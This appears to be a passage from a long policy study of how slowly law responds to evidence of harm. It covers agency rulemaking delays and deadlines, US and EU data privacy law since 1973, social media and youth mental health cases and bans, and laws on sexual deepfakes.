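| --- | --- | --- |
| The department "shall" or "must" write rules | 72 | 45 (63%) |
| The department "may" write rules | 318 | 115 (36%) |
| All | 390 | 160 (41%) |

Where a proposal followed, the median wait for the first one was 19 or 20 months. The statute's wording also affected speed. Among the 348 statutes passed from 1950 onwards, about half of those that ordered a rule led to a proposal within a year, compared with fewer than a fifth of those that only allowed one. After four years the shares were about 60% and 25%.

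An agency that never uses an optional power has not disobeyed anyone, so the 41% means little by itself. The difference between "shall" and "may" is more interesting, but Congress probably writes "shall" when it cares more about the subject, and that interest could be what prompts the agency to act. Yackee and Yackee tried to allow for this by comparing statutes with similar numbers of sponsors, lengths and levels of scholarly attention, and the gap remained at about 20 percentage points. The wording itself plausibly has some effect, though they could not measure everything that makes a law important to Congress.

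The department often failed to make rules even when a statute required them. Of the 72 statutes that did, 27 had produced no rules, and the department left some of these requirements unanswered for 20 years or more. Yackee and Yackee doubt that a lack of staff or money explains this, because the department kept issuing optional rules while the required ones waited. Officials may have disagreed with the policy, or a later Congress may have stopped wanting it. Resources do seem to have mattered for the optional powers, which the department used sooner when it had more staff and a smaller backlog.

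### Deadlines

Congress can also give an agency a deadline. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards had a timetable set by a statute or a court, and they took 55 months on average. The other 49 averaged about 100 months, calculated from GAO's figures. But for at least three of the nine, Congress also excused OSHA from steps such as taking public comments, so the timetable was not the only difference.

In the Interior data, only 27 of the 390 statutes contained a deadline, and none did before 1967. Yackee and Yackee estimate that a deadline raised the chance of a final rule from about 39% to 60%. With so few cases, the estimate is uncertain and is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

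Agencies miss more than half of the deadlines that Congress sets. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, published the largest count. Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (2015) collected more than 4,320 deadlines from 1995 to 2014. Nearly 2,700 of them had enough information to check, and agencies had missed over 1,400 of those. But they met nearly 80% of the deadlines set by judges. Pierce cites an older study in which the EPA met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act.

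Atherley attributes the gap partly to enforcement. Congress cannot in practice sue an agency that ignores its deadline. Anyone else has to show a right to sue, and the court then weighs whether the delay is unreasonable instead of applying the deadline. Deadlines work better when outsiders can enforce them. The environmental group WildEarth Guardians sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over late answers to endangered species petitions that the service agreed to a joint work plan.

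Judges may also set more realistic dates, because by the time a case reaches them the agency can explain how much work remains. Congress often demands a rule within two years, although agencies take 500 to 600 days on average just to turn a proposal into a final rule. Research that Atherley reviews links deadlines to faster proposals but also to poorer analysis and planning errors. A missed deadline can still help, because a rule that arrives a year late might otherwise have arrived five years later or never.

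The European Commission also misses deadlines. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that it took 14.5 months on average to draft decisions on dangerous chemicals, when the law allows three. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, examined 1,109 chemical files for *Need for Speed* (2022) and concluded that the EU takes about a decade to control a harmful chemical. Like Public Citizen, the group wants stricter rules, so both had reason to emphasise delay.

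### What each study timed

| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice | Final rule | 7 years 9 months on average |
| Interior rules proposed 1950–75 | Proposal | Final rule | About 90% within a year |
| Interior rules proposed 1976–90 | Proposal | Final rule | About 65% within a year |
| 90 EPA rules on air pollution | Start of the agency's work | Final rule | About 5½ years on average |
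| Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First listing in the agenda | Final rule | 2.4 years on average |
| 390 Interior statutes, 1947–87 | Statute | First proposal | Median of 19 or 20 months, if there was one |
| EU decisions on chemicals | Opinion from the EU's chemicals agency | Commission's draft decision | 14.5 months on average |

These studies all measure time from a point after a government has begun to act, so their results cannot be compared directly with the lags in the histories. For example, GAO counts 2.6 years for OSHA's tightening of its asbestos limit, from the agency's announcement of the work in October 1983 to the new limit in June 1986. American doctors had published X-ray evidence of lung damage in asbestos workers 65 years before that announcement.

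These studies also stop timing too soon, before any lawsuit or compliance date. Such a study would record a delay of about two years for the FDA's first rule requiring picture warnings on cigarette packs, although a court struck down the rule and the packs still carry no pictures.

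## Online privacy, from 1973 to now

Principles for protecting personal data came early, whereas no one drafted a law on cigarette warnings until doctors had counted thousands of lung cancer deaths. An American advisory committee set out the data principles in 1973, about twenty years before the public began to use the web. The European Union has since made similar principles binding on nearly every company, while the United States has applied them mostly to government files, children and a few industries.

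### The principles of 1973

In the 1960s, US federal agencies began moving their records onto computers, and some officials proposed a national data bank. Zang (2024), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, describes the resistance in Congress, which held its first hearing on the subject in July 1966. In 1972, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee to study the risks. Its members included computer specialists, lawyers, state legislators and a union official.

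The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), the committee's report, admits that most members probably felt no urgency when they first met. No disaster changed their minds. They heard more than 100 witnesses and came to believe that people were losing control over what organisations recorded about them. They proposed five principles of fair information practice:

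1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People can find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People can prevent an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People can correct their records.
5. An organisation that holds personal data must make sure it is reliable enough for its purpose and guard against misuse.

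The committee wanted Congress to impose these principles on all automated systems, including those of private companies, with criminal penalties and a right to sue. Few companies had built their business on personal data, so on Collingridge's account the technology was still easy to control.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate. The act applied the principles only to federal agencies. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, from the Committee on Government Operations, shows that the senators planned to have a commission study private data banks before anyone regulated them. According to a 1976 law review note, *Privacy Act of 1974*, the act left state, local and private systems "essentially unaffected". In its 1977 report, the commission favoured separate rules for each industry, but Congress passed few of them.

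The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the first major American privacy law, already covered one industry, the agencies that report on people's credit. Some European countries went much further. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 and West Germany's federal law of 1977 covered private companies' computer files as well as the government's. Zang argues that the American hearings helped inspire these laws, though the influence ran both ways, since the American committee had read a Swedish report on the same subject.

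### Europe's directive and regulation

By the late 1980s several members of the European Community, including Italy and Spain, still had no data protection law. Countries with such a law could block transfers of personal data to countries without one. In 1989 the French regulator stopped Fiat from sending its French employees' records to Italy until the company signed a contract to protect them. The European Commission worried that such disputes would obstruct the single market, so in 1990 it proposed a common standard, as much for trade as for privacy.

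The Community, by then part of the European Union, adopted the Data Protection Directive in October 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state must meet by passing its own law. Member states had three years to do this, and several missed the deadline. In 2000 the European Commission decided to take five of them to court, including France and Germany. France did not finish passing its law until 2004.

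The result was a set of national laws that differed in their details and penalties. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed to replace them with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would bind companies directly.

| Stage | 1995 directive | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | 1990 | January 2012 |
| Adoption | October 1995 | April 2016 |
| Date it applied | October 1998, missed by several states | 25 May 2018 |
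| Proposal to adoption | About 5 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Adoption to application | 3 years | 2 years 1 month |

Members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments to the GDPR, many of them after heavy lobbying by companies. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much data the US government collected from internet companies. The disclosures strengthened the case for a strict law, and the Parliament approved its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. National governments took 15 months longer to agree on their version. They argued about which country's regulator should supervise a company that operates across the EU, and about the burden on small firms. The final negotiations took six months. Companies then had two years to prepare.

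The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses personal data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has been slow. An Austrian campaign group complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the regulation began to apply, and the Irish regulator announced its decision in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. Meta, which owns both services, has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handled the case for the whole EU.

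### The request for an American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying online privacy in 1995. In March 1998, its staff examined more than 1,400 websites. Of the 674 that represented American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. Of the 212 sites aimed at children, 89% collected personal information from children, and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control.

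The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data that June. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months later, according to FTC records. The law requires sites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Congress did not adopt the FTC's suggestion that parents of older children should be able to have information removed. The FTC proposed the detailed rule in April 1999, and it took effect in April 2000, less than two years after the survey results came out. The law probably came faster because few companies wanted to argue in public for collecting data from young children without asking their parents.

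For adults, the FTC gave the industry time to regulate itself. Its next survey, in early 2000, appears in the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000). It tested sites against four standards derived from the principles of 1973:

- **Notice:** The site says what it collects and how it uses it.
- **Choice:** Visitors have some say over other uses of their information.
- **Access:** They can see and correct it.
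- **Security:** The site protects it.

In a sample of 335 busy sites, 88% posted at least one statement about privacy. The 1998 figure was 14%, but that sample included many small sites, so much of the apparent improvement came from the change of sample. Among roughly the hundred most popular sites, the share rose from 71% to 100%. But only 20% of the sites in the larger sample that collected personal information at least partly met all four standards. About 8% displayed a seal from one of the industry's own privacy programmes. The survey recorded only what sites promised, not whether they kept those promises.

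In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to send Congress a report asking for a general online privacy law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the FTC's change of position unwarranted. Commissioner Thomas Leary agreed only in part. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he warned that people who see any mention of privacy on a site may wrongly assume that the site protects them, and he supported legislation on clearer disclosure. Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman said it was too soon for broad legislation, and the attacks of 11 September turned attention to security.

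### Cambridge Analytica and California

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 installed it. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect information about a user's friends, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had never heard of it. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

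The *Guardian* reported part of the story in December 2015, but little happened. In March 2018 a former employee described the operation to the press, and within weeks Facebook's chief executive testified to Congress. The effect on voters was probably much smaller than people assumed during the scandal. Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had relied largely on common methods and seemed to have exaggerated how much data it held.

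California passed the first general state privacy law three months after the scandal. As with the quick statutes on drugs and coal mines, the work was already under way. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been funding a ballot initiative on privacy since 2017 and had gathered more than 600,000 signatures. Legislators offered to pass a law if he withdrew it. Companies also preferred a statute, because legislators can amend one far more easily than a measure approved by voters. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June 2018, the last day he could withdraw the initiative, and the law took effect in January 2020.

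### The bills in Congress

The United States still had no general federal privacy law in December 2026. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes three attempts:

- **2022:** The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the data companies could collect. Quinlan writes that it never left committee, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 that July. The full House never voted on it.
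- **2024:** The American Privacy Rights Act had sponsors from both parties and both chambers. House leaders opposed it, and the committee cancelled its vote.
- **2026:** Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April. At a hearing in June the two parties disagreed over state laws, and the bill has not passed.

All three would have overridden many state laws. Companies want a single national standard, while California's representatives and many privacy groups refuse to give up stronger state protections. Tobacco companies won a similar bargain in the labelling act of 1965. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one, but it also gives more legislators a state law to defend.

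Four states passed general privacy laws in 2026. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, counts 23 states with such laws. Salow's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026) counts 24, probably because it includes Florida, whose law mainly applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Some of these laws are not yet in force. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, the Louisiana and Oklahoma laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and Alabama's on 1 May. Vermont's takes effect in 2028.

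Most of the state laws let people see, correct and delete their data. Companies may sell the data or use it for targeted advertising unless the person opts out, but sensitive data usually requires consent. In most of these states, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Salow argues that the laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, but people in more than half the states have no such rights under state law.

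### Why the clock is hard to start

Privacy harms can't be counted the way an asbestos inspector could count sick workers, partly because people seldom know who holds their data or what a company has decided based on it. The loss to each person can also be tiny even when the total is large. Facebook eventually paid a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices, or about $57 for each of the 87 million people in the Cambridge Analytica affair.

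Experts also disagree about whether misuse of data harms people when no money is lost. The FTC's 2000 report relied heavily on opinion polls, in which 92% of consumers were concerned about misuse of their data, and on estimates of lost trade. By one estimate, such fears cost companies up to $2.8 billion in online sales in 1999. These figures measure worry, and people could worry too much or fail to worry about harms that nobody has noticed.

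American courts have usually required more tangible harm. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), which Zang counts among the rulings that weakened the Privacy Act, the government had disclosed the Social Security number of a man claiming black lung benefits. He said the disclosure had distressed him, but the Supreme Court held that he could not collect the act's minimum payment of $1,000 without proving actual damages. In 2021 the court considered the case of a credit agency that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. It allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages for the error because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, since nobody outside the agency had seen the false label.

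European law avoids much of this difficulty by treating data protection as a right. A regulator can fine a company for breaking the rules without showing that the breach harmed anyone. This makes it easier to start regulating but harder to tell whether a rule has done any good.

### What existing law could reach

The FTC could act against companies that broke their promises without a new statute, because a 1914 act, as later amended, prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. The resulting order, final in August 2012, required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed, and to have independent privacy assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC found that Facebook had violated the order and imposed the $5 billion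 penalty, equal to about 9% of its revenue the year before. No European regulator has imposed a privacy fine nearly as large.

The same case shows the weakness of relying on the old law. Kogan's app collected its data in 2014, while the order was in force and assessors were reviewing the company. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so without the earlier order there would have been no penalty. In a 2000 report, the FTC acknowledged that it generally could not even require a company to have a privacy policy, so a company that promised little left the FTC with few promises to enforce.

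Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States has repeatedly used laws written for other purposes instead of passing new ones, and that this allowed corporate surveillance to spread. Their argument fits the evidence better than the view that existing law was sufficient, because FTC orders gave some protection to the customers of companies that had already been caught but set no general limit on what other companies could collect.

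### The five dates

| Date | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 1966, the American hearings on a national data bank | The same |
| Strong evidence | Not reached; experts still dispute what counts as harm | Not reached, for the same reason |
| First binding rule | 1995, the directive; national laws from the 1970s | 1998, the children's privacy act; 1970 for credit records |
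| Controlling rule | 2016, the GDPR | Not reached by December 2026; California's law dates from 2018 |
| Full effect | 2018 | Not reached |

The EU adopted the GDPR 43 years after the American committee published its principles. After 53 years, the United States still has not applied them to companies in general. Europe looks much faster if we count from the spread of the web in the mid-1990s, because the directive arrived at about the same time as the first online shops. Choosing the GDPR as the controlling rule is also generous, because companies still track people across the web in Europe, often after a visitor has clicked "accept" on a banner without reading it.

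## Social media and the law, from 1996 to now

American privacy law left internet companies largely free to collect data about their users. In 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, Congress was even more lenient toward them over what users posted.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for an anonymous message that accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy screened its message boards, so the judge treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. Four years earlier a federal judge had ruled in favour of CompuServe, which did not screen. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving everything up.

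Congress removed this incentive in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Nobody may treat a website as the publisher of what its users write, and a site that removes offensive material in good faith keeps its protection. Courts read the section broadly. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the phone number of a man named Kenneth Zeran. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. In 1997 an appeals court held that America Online was immune from his lawsuit even after it knew about the posts.

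Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. The protection is useful, because no site could check millions of comments for libel. But it also led judges to dismiss many lawsuits before the companies had to hand over internal documents. The public learned what tobacco companies knew from such documents, which those companies had to hand over in lawsuits.

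### Studies of mental health

The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, on thin evidence. Depression rates among American teenagers began to rise around then, as smartphones spread. Many other things changed in the same years, so researchers have looked for comparisons that better isolate the effect of social media.

The most convincing study of social media's effect on mental health uses the fact that Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges to a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges still waiting for it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard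 deviations on their index, which they estimated was about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

That shift is small for an average student but has a larger effect at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of students are above the threshold for serious symptoms, moving everyone by 0.085 standard deviations raises the share to about 11.6%, or 16 more students in every thousand. The main weakness of this evidence is that Facebook in 2004 was a website for college students, without smartphones or an algorithm that chose what they saw. The effect on a 13-year-old using Instagram today could be larger or smaller.

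Experiments can test current products, though mostly on adults. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied about 1,700 American users and paid a randomly chosen group, roughly a third of them, to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They reported that deactivating improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A larger experiment before the 2020 election, published in 2025, covered about 35,000 users. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with leaving for one week, and the improvement for Instagram was 0.04. Participants knew they had left, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

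Survey evidence is less alarming. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed data on 355,358 British and American teenagers. Researchers can define "well-being" and "use" in many ways, so they tested every reasonable combination of definitions. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being.

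The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt objected that this averaged social media with television and girls with boys. They found correlations of up to about 0.2 for girls and social media alone, which would explain about 4% of the variation. Part of that correlation could arise because unhappy girls spend more time online.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. When an experiment takes one person off Facebook, their friends stay on it, so that person may miss out on invitations and jokes. The college study measured what happened when a whole community joined. If most of the harm comes from everyone being on the platform, experiments on individuals will understate it.

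Experts reviewing the same literature have reached different conclusions. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. That December a committee of the National Academies of Sciences found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Both statements can be true, because the Surgeon General was looking for proof of safety and the committee was looking for proof of harm.

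The reviews of 2026 have not settled how far social media harms teenagers' mental health. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of earlier reviews found only small associations with mental health, but considers harm to vulnerable young teenagers plausible. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026) concludes that the evidence does not support a simple model based on screen time, and suggests that the risk depends more on how vulnerable a teenager is, what the algorithm shows and whether use has become compulsive. Haidt and Zach Rausch, by contrast, argue that the harms have reached population scale and justify keeping children off the platforms until 16.

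The companies hold much of the data that could resolve this. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how they withdrew data they had once shared voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shut down its public monitoring tool in 2024. Belli helped found a research team at Twitter and has first-hand knowledge of the period.

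### The documents of 2021

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook had been telling the public and Congress that the research on social media and well-being was inconclusive.

The documents proved that staff had warned managers about a problem the company played down, but not that Instagram had caused it. The researchers had asked teenagers for their own opinion of the app's effect, with no comparison group, and some of the samples were tiny. Facebook pointed out that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

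A later and potentially more damaging disclosure came in a court filing unsealed in November 2025. It alleges that Meta ran a test in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. It says the method was flawed.

### Germany, the European Union and Britain

The first European rules covered illegal posts. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms with more than two million German users to remove obviously illegal material, such as incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a complaint. The maximum fine was €50 million. Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe, since the law punished them only for removing too little.

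The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, covers platform design as well as individual posts. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to children and to mental health, and give approved researchers access to data. The act applied to the largest platforms from August 2023 and to the rest from February 2024. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The first, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers.

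Britain took longer. Ministers published their plans in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. In 2022, a coroner concluded that viewing large amounts of material about self-harm had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old. The Act's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, more than six years after the plans were published.

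### Australia's minimum age

Australia moved much faster. On 21 November 2024, the government introduced a bill to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Parliament passed it eight days later, after giving the public about a day to comment. The minimum age took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but children and parents face no penalties.

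*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, describes a government-commissioned study that supported the ban. Of Australians aged 10 to 15, 96% used social media, about 70% had seen harmful content and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. The figures do not show how much these experiences hurt the children or whether a ban would help.

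The first official results come from the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The commissioner, who enforces the ban, surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children just before it began and about 1,000 of them again three months later. The figure for use without an account is from Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

| | Before the ban | Three months later |
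| --- | --- | --- |
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most kids their age use it | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents at least somewhat in favour of the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

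Account holding fell by about a fifth. Half of the children who kept an account said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. This is little evidence of whether social media harms them, because most of those who had been using it were still using it. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

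Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) summarises a smaller survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, in which only about 27% of the banned 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Most of them believed their friends were still using the platforms. Parents and politicians had hoped a ban would move everyone off at once and so free children from the pressure to be where their friends are, but this works only if most children leave.

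Enforcement has become stricter since then. The commissioner has been investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta has removed 1,536,000 accounts since the ban began. Meta counts accounts rather than children, and a child can have several or open a new one. Australia's highest court heard a challenge from the discussion site Reddit in November. An independent review is due within two years of the ban's start.

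Other governments did not wait for the results. The lower house of the French parliament voted for a minimum age of 15 in January 2026, and by February Spain and Greece had also said they would pursue bans. Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts on high-risk platforms in March. According to BMJ Group, experts writing in a medical journal warned that restrictions may reduce some harms and shift others, and wanted evaluations to cover schooling and friendships as well as screen time. There was already some sign of a shift in Australia, where children used messaging apps and online games more often after the ban.

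### The American trials of 2026

American states have passed their own age limits and design rules since 2023, but judges have blocked several of them under the First Amendment. Lawsuits have achieved more. Since 2022, thousands of families, school districts and states have sued the platforms, mostly over features such as endless scrolling and notifications. They argue that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what users post, does not apply to features the platforms design themselves.

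On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their services since childhood, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

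The judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. Appeal judges may yet reject the distinction between design and content. Critics argue, for example in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), that an endless feed attracts people only because of the posts in it, so suing over the feed gets around Section 230 and would also threaten small websites.

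The largest case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023 for designing features that encouraged compulsive use, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, expected the trial to last six to eight weeks. After eight days Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the 29 states' deal the same day.

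The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's terms. Users under 18 get a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check compliance.

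*Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if other platforms adopt similar protections. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so even the full amount averages less than 1% of that revenue a year. The limits on use may matter more than the money, though they bind only Meta. If its rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nightly block starts at 10 p.m.

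Congress has moved more slowly than the courts. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors. Opponents fear that companies would respond by removing lawful posts on sensitive subjects.

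In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, expected a clash over the omission, and several senators called the package "toothless". In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act again, but the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

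### The comparison with tobacco

Campaigners and state officials often compare Meta with the tobacco companies, whose conduct was similar in some ways. Both told the public that the question of harm was open while their own research pointed to harm, and both settled with nearly all the states. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) ranks the Meta deal as the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements of the 1990s.

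The evidence that social media causes harm is weaker than the evidence on smoking. Smoking multiplied lung cancer deaths about tenfold, too much for a hidden trait to explain easily. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited a study in which teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about double the risk of poor mental health. By Cornfield's argument about smoking, a hidden trait would need to be only about twice as common among heavy users to explain that. Loneliness or trouble at home could easily be that trait.

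Social media also has benefits that cigarettes lack, such as contact with friends, and some Australian children said they missed it. But a small average effect can do a lot of damage when nearly every teenager is exposed, and averages can hide severe harm to a few.

Leaded petrol is a closer comparison in one respect, because its makers controlled nearly all the research on it, and the platforms control the data outsiders would need. But mental health can change within weeks, so researchers can run experiments that would have been impossible for lung cancer. If companies had to cooperate, the answer might take years instead of decades.

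### The five dates

| Date | Social media and young people's mental health |
| --- | --- |
| First warning | 2011, the paediatricians' report |
| Strong evidence | 2022 at the earliest, the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges; not reached if most experts must agree |
| First binding rule | 2022, the EU's Digital Services Act; Germany's 2017 law covered only illegal posts |
| Controlling rule | Not reached by December 2026; Australia's 2024 act would qualify if most under-16s left |
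| Full effect | Not reached |

The first binding rule came 11 years after the first warning, somewhat faster than for cigarettes, which took 15 years even counting only from strong evidence. If the college study counts as strong evidence, the EU acted in the same year as the study and Australia two years after it. If it does not, both acted before the evidence was strong, as the EPA did with leaded petrol, and their laws could still turn out to be false positives.

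## Laws on AI harms, from 2017 to December 2026

The European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first broad European rules on social media, by contrast, came 18 years after Facebook opened. But the early AI proposal does not show how quickly law has dealt with any particular harm. AI covers things as different as a faked nude photograph, a chatbot that a lonely teenager confides in and software that breaks into another company's computers, and the first warning and the delay before a legal response differ for each.

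### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made with software, of something that never happened. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, and the press reported on them that December. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

Intimate deepfakes shared without consent injure the victim as soon as other people see them, so the harm could be established without epidemiological studies. Virginia made sharing them a crime in July 2019, about 19 months after the first reports. Congress followed in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within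 48 hours of a victim's request.

The first deepfakes took some technical skill and many pictures of the victim, but later "nudification" apps could produce a fake nude from a single photograph. A law against sharing images does little about the apps, whereas the EU's ban covers them. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies also may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, against making this material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

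The ban became law quickly because a bill was already under way, as with the American drug and mine safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it, but the proposal did not mention nudification. Legislators added the ban in 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. The ban began to apply less than five months after the amendment passed.

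It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It should make the apps harder to find and sell, but enforcing it against anonymous developers outside Europe will be difficult, and people can run freely available image models on their own computers. The AI Act also largely exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a case such as a teenager making a fake image of a classmate falls mainly under national criminal law.

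### Chatbots and self-harm

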